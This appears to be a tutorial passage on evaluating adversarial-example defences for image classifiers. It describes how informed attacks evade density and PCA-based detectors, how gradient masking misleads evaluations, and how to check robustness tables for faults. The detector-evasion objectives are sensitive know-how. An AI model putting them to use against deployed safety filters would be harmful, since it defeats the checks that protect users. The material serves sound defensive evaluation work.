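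A density detector rejects inputs that are far from the training examples of the predicted class in a network's last hidden layer. It resembles an RBF classifier on learned features. It detected ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. An informed attacker evaded it on MNIST too by adding a penalty for low density, though the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81. The penalty is much like the term Biggio and colleagues used in 2013 to steer towards legitimate samples.

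One defence used linear SVMs to detect adversarial examples from the principal components of a network's hidden layers. The first SVM reportedly caught 80% of the adversarial examples from an older attack, with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, it caught 62% and falsely flagged 37% of unaltered images, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it.

Detectors can also rely on a quirk of the dataset. Attacks on MNIST change the least important principal components much more than natural variation does, but Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in the original digits. An attacker can avoid this detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable difference.

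### Attacking the defence as part of the system

An evaluator should treat the filter, the feature extractor, the classifier and any detector as one system. For an SVM with score $g$ and a detector whose score $D$ is positive when it rejects an input, a suitable objective is

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c_1\max\bigl(y\,g(x+\delta)+\kappa,\,0\bigr)+c_2\max\bigl(D(x+\delta)+\kappa',\,0\bigr).$$

Here $g$ and $D$ include every preprocessing step. The small constants $\kappa$ and $\kappa'$ ensure that the altered input gets past both boundaries. To evade the density detector, Carlini and Wagner first found a misclassified image and then added the detection penalty, which let them weight each stage differently.

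An attack that accounts for a defence can still be too weak to test it. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout defence took the detector into account, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The detector computed uncertainty from probabilities, whose scale varies so much that no single penalty weight worked. They then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network and averaged the usual penalty over them, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had published only the first attempt, the defence would have looked much stronger.

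It also helps to run the attack without knowledge of the defence. If this attack succeeds, the defence has failed and the evaluator can stop. If only the informed attack succeeds, training a copy of the system on separate data will show whether an attacker without access to the original could also succeed.

### Checking the numbers against each other

An evaluator who uses gradient attacks should also run gradient-free ones, because the two kinds can fail for different reasons. HopSkipJump, Square Attack and attacks transferred from a surrogate model are reasonable choices. The evaluator should repeat the runs with more steps and different starting points, and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each input.

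The evaluator should then raise the budget until accuracy collapses. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all these grey images the same label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. With ten equally common classes, that limit is 10%, and a higher measured accuracy means the attack has failed, whatever the defence.

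Exact distances are better still, and the evaluator can compute them for linear SVMs, tree ensembles and 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers. For RBF SVMs, the evaluator can at least compute a robustness certificate.

If accuracy under attack falls below the certified accuracy at the same budget, there is a mistake in the attack or the certificate.

Robust accuracy should always be reported together with clean accuracy. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at minimum, the share of attacks a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate inputs. They also advise against testing only on MNIST, because the density detector that helped there was useless on CIFAR-10.

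### Signs of gradient masking

Several patterns in the results suggest that a gradient attack has failed on a classifier that is actually weak:

- A gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient attack, as with the Laplacian random-feature classifiers described below.
- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one with the same budget, as with a linear SVM tested in July 2026.
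- Accuracy barely falls as the budget grows.
- Extra steps change nothing, as when the zeroth-order attack ZOO met boosted trees.
- A different starting point or a rewritten score succeeds where the plain gradient failed, as with narrow RBF kernels.

The table gives the accuracy of the Laplacian random-feature classifier in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* on KMNIST characters at each budget. Clean accuracy was 89.4%, and SPSA is the gradient-free attack.

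| Attack | 1/255 | 8/255 | 20/255 | 55/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.2% | 84.6% | 81.1% | 59.4% |
| SPSA | 77.1% | 30.1% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

A one-dimensional example shows how the high-frequency waves in such a classifier's score can mislead an attacker. Let the score be

$$g(x)=-x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, so the attacker should increase $x$. But the slope is $-1+10\cos(1000x)$, which has the wrong sign at nearly half of all positions. If the attacker instead estimates the slope from two points 0.1 on either side of $x$, the ripple changes the estimate by at most 0.1, so the sign is always correct. SPSA's larger steps average out the fastest ripples in the same way.

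### A linear SVM that seemed to resist iterative attacks

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports attacks on a linear SVM that was trained on the ten MNIST digits and was 90.5% accurate on clean images. Averaged over three runs, its accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack was higher with the iterative attack at every budget.

| Attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
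| FGSM, one step | 75.8% | 54.3% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| PGD, several steps | 78.0% | 55.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% |

The paper's discussion section overstates the effect because it gives PGD's accuracy at a budget of 0.02 as 78.0%, which is the figure for 0.01. This makes a gap of about one point look like 24 points.

The researchers suggest that small steps move the image across the boundary early, after which the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. But an image that has crossed the boundary is already misclassified, so stalling there can't explain the higher accuracy. They rightly warn that the result doesn't show greater robustness.

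A linear SVM has an exact worst case that does not depend on the attack used. With two classes, one FGSM step finds it, and PGD should end at the same point. With ten classes, finding it requires checking each of the nine wrong classes separately. The true robust accuracy is therefore no higher than the lower figure in each column, and may be lower still.

PGD may have switched from one wrong class to another partway through and wasted some of its budget. The researchers also added a calibration step that converts the SVM's scores to probabilities, so the gradients may not have matched the labels they measured. Either way, the gap is a reason to doubt the attack code, which could fail much more badly on a classifier that has no exact answer to check it against.

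Another of the signs appears in that study's random forest, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 41.1% without an attack to 40.3% at the largest budget. The attacks were crafted on a logistic regression surrogate, so the flat curve mainly shows that they did not transfer to the forest.

### Reading a results table

Suppose a paper tests thresholding on photographs of two equally common classes. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, all budgets are $L_\infty$, and the attacks keep pixel values in that range. The paper concludes that thresholding raises accuracy under PGD from 68% to 90%.

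| Classifier | Clean | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.02 | Square Attack, 0.02 | PGD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 95% | 41% | 68% | 57% | 0% |
| Linear SVM on thresholded pixels | 93% | 93% | 90% | 47% | 85% |

In the top row, PGD is a weaker attack than FGSM on a two-class linear SVM. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for this model, so the robust accuracy is 41%, not the 68% that the paper uses as its baseline. The PGD code has a fault. It might, for instance, take ten steps of 0.001, which would cover only half the budget.

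The gradient is zero in the bottom row, so FGSM changes no pixels and accuracy stays at exactly 93%. A working attack with a budget of 0.5 would not leave accuracy at 85%, because the attacker could turn every photograph grey and reduce it to 50%. The 90% at the small budget is also too high, since Square Attack, which needs no gradient, lowers accuracy to 47% at that budget.

The table doesn't show whether thresholding helped at all, because 47% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The stump calculation determines this by flipping every pixel that is within 0.02 of the threshold and whose flip helps the attacker. If the result were 44%, thresholding would have raised robust accuracy by three points instead of 22, and lowered clean accuracy by two.
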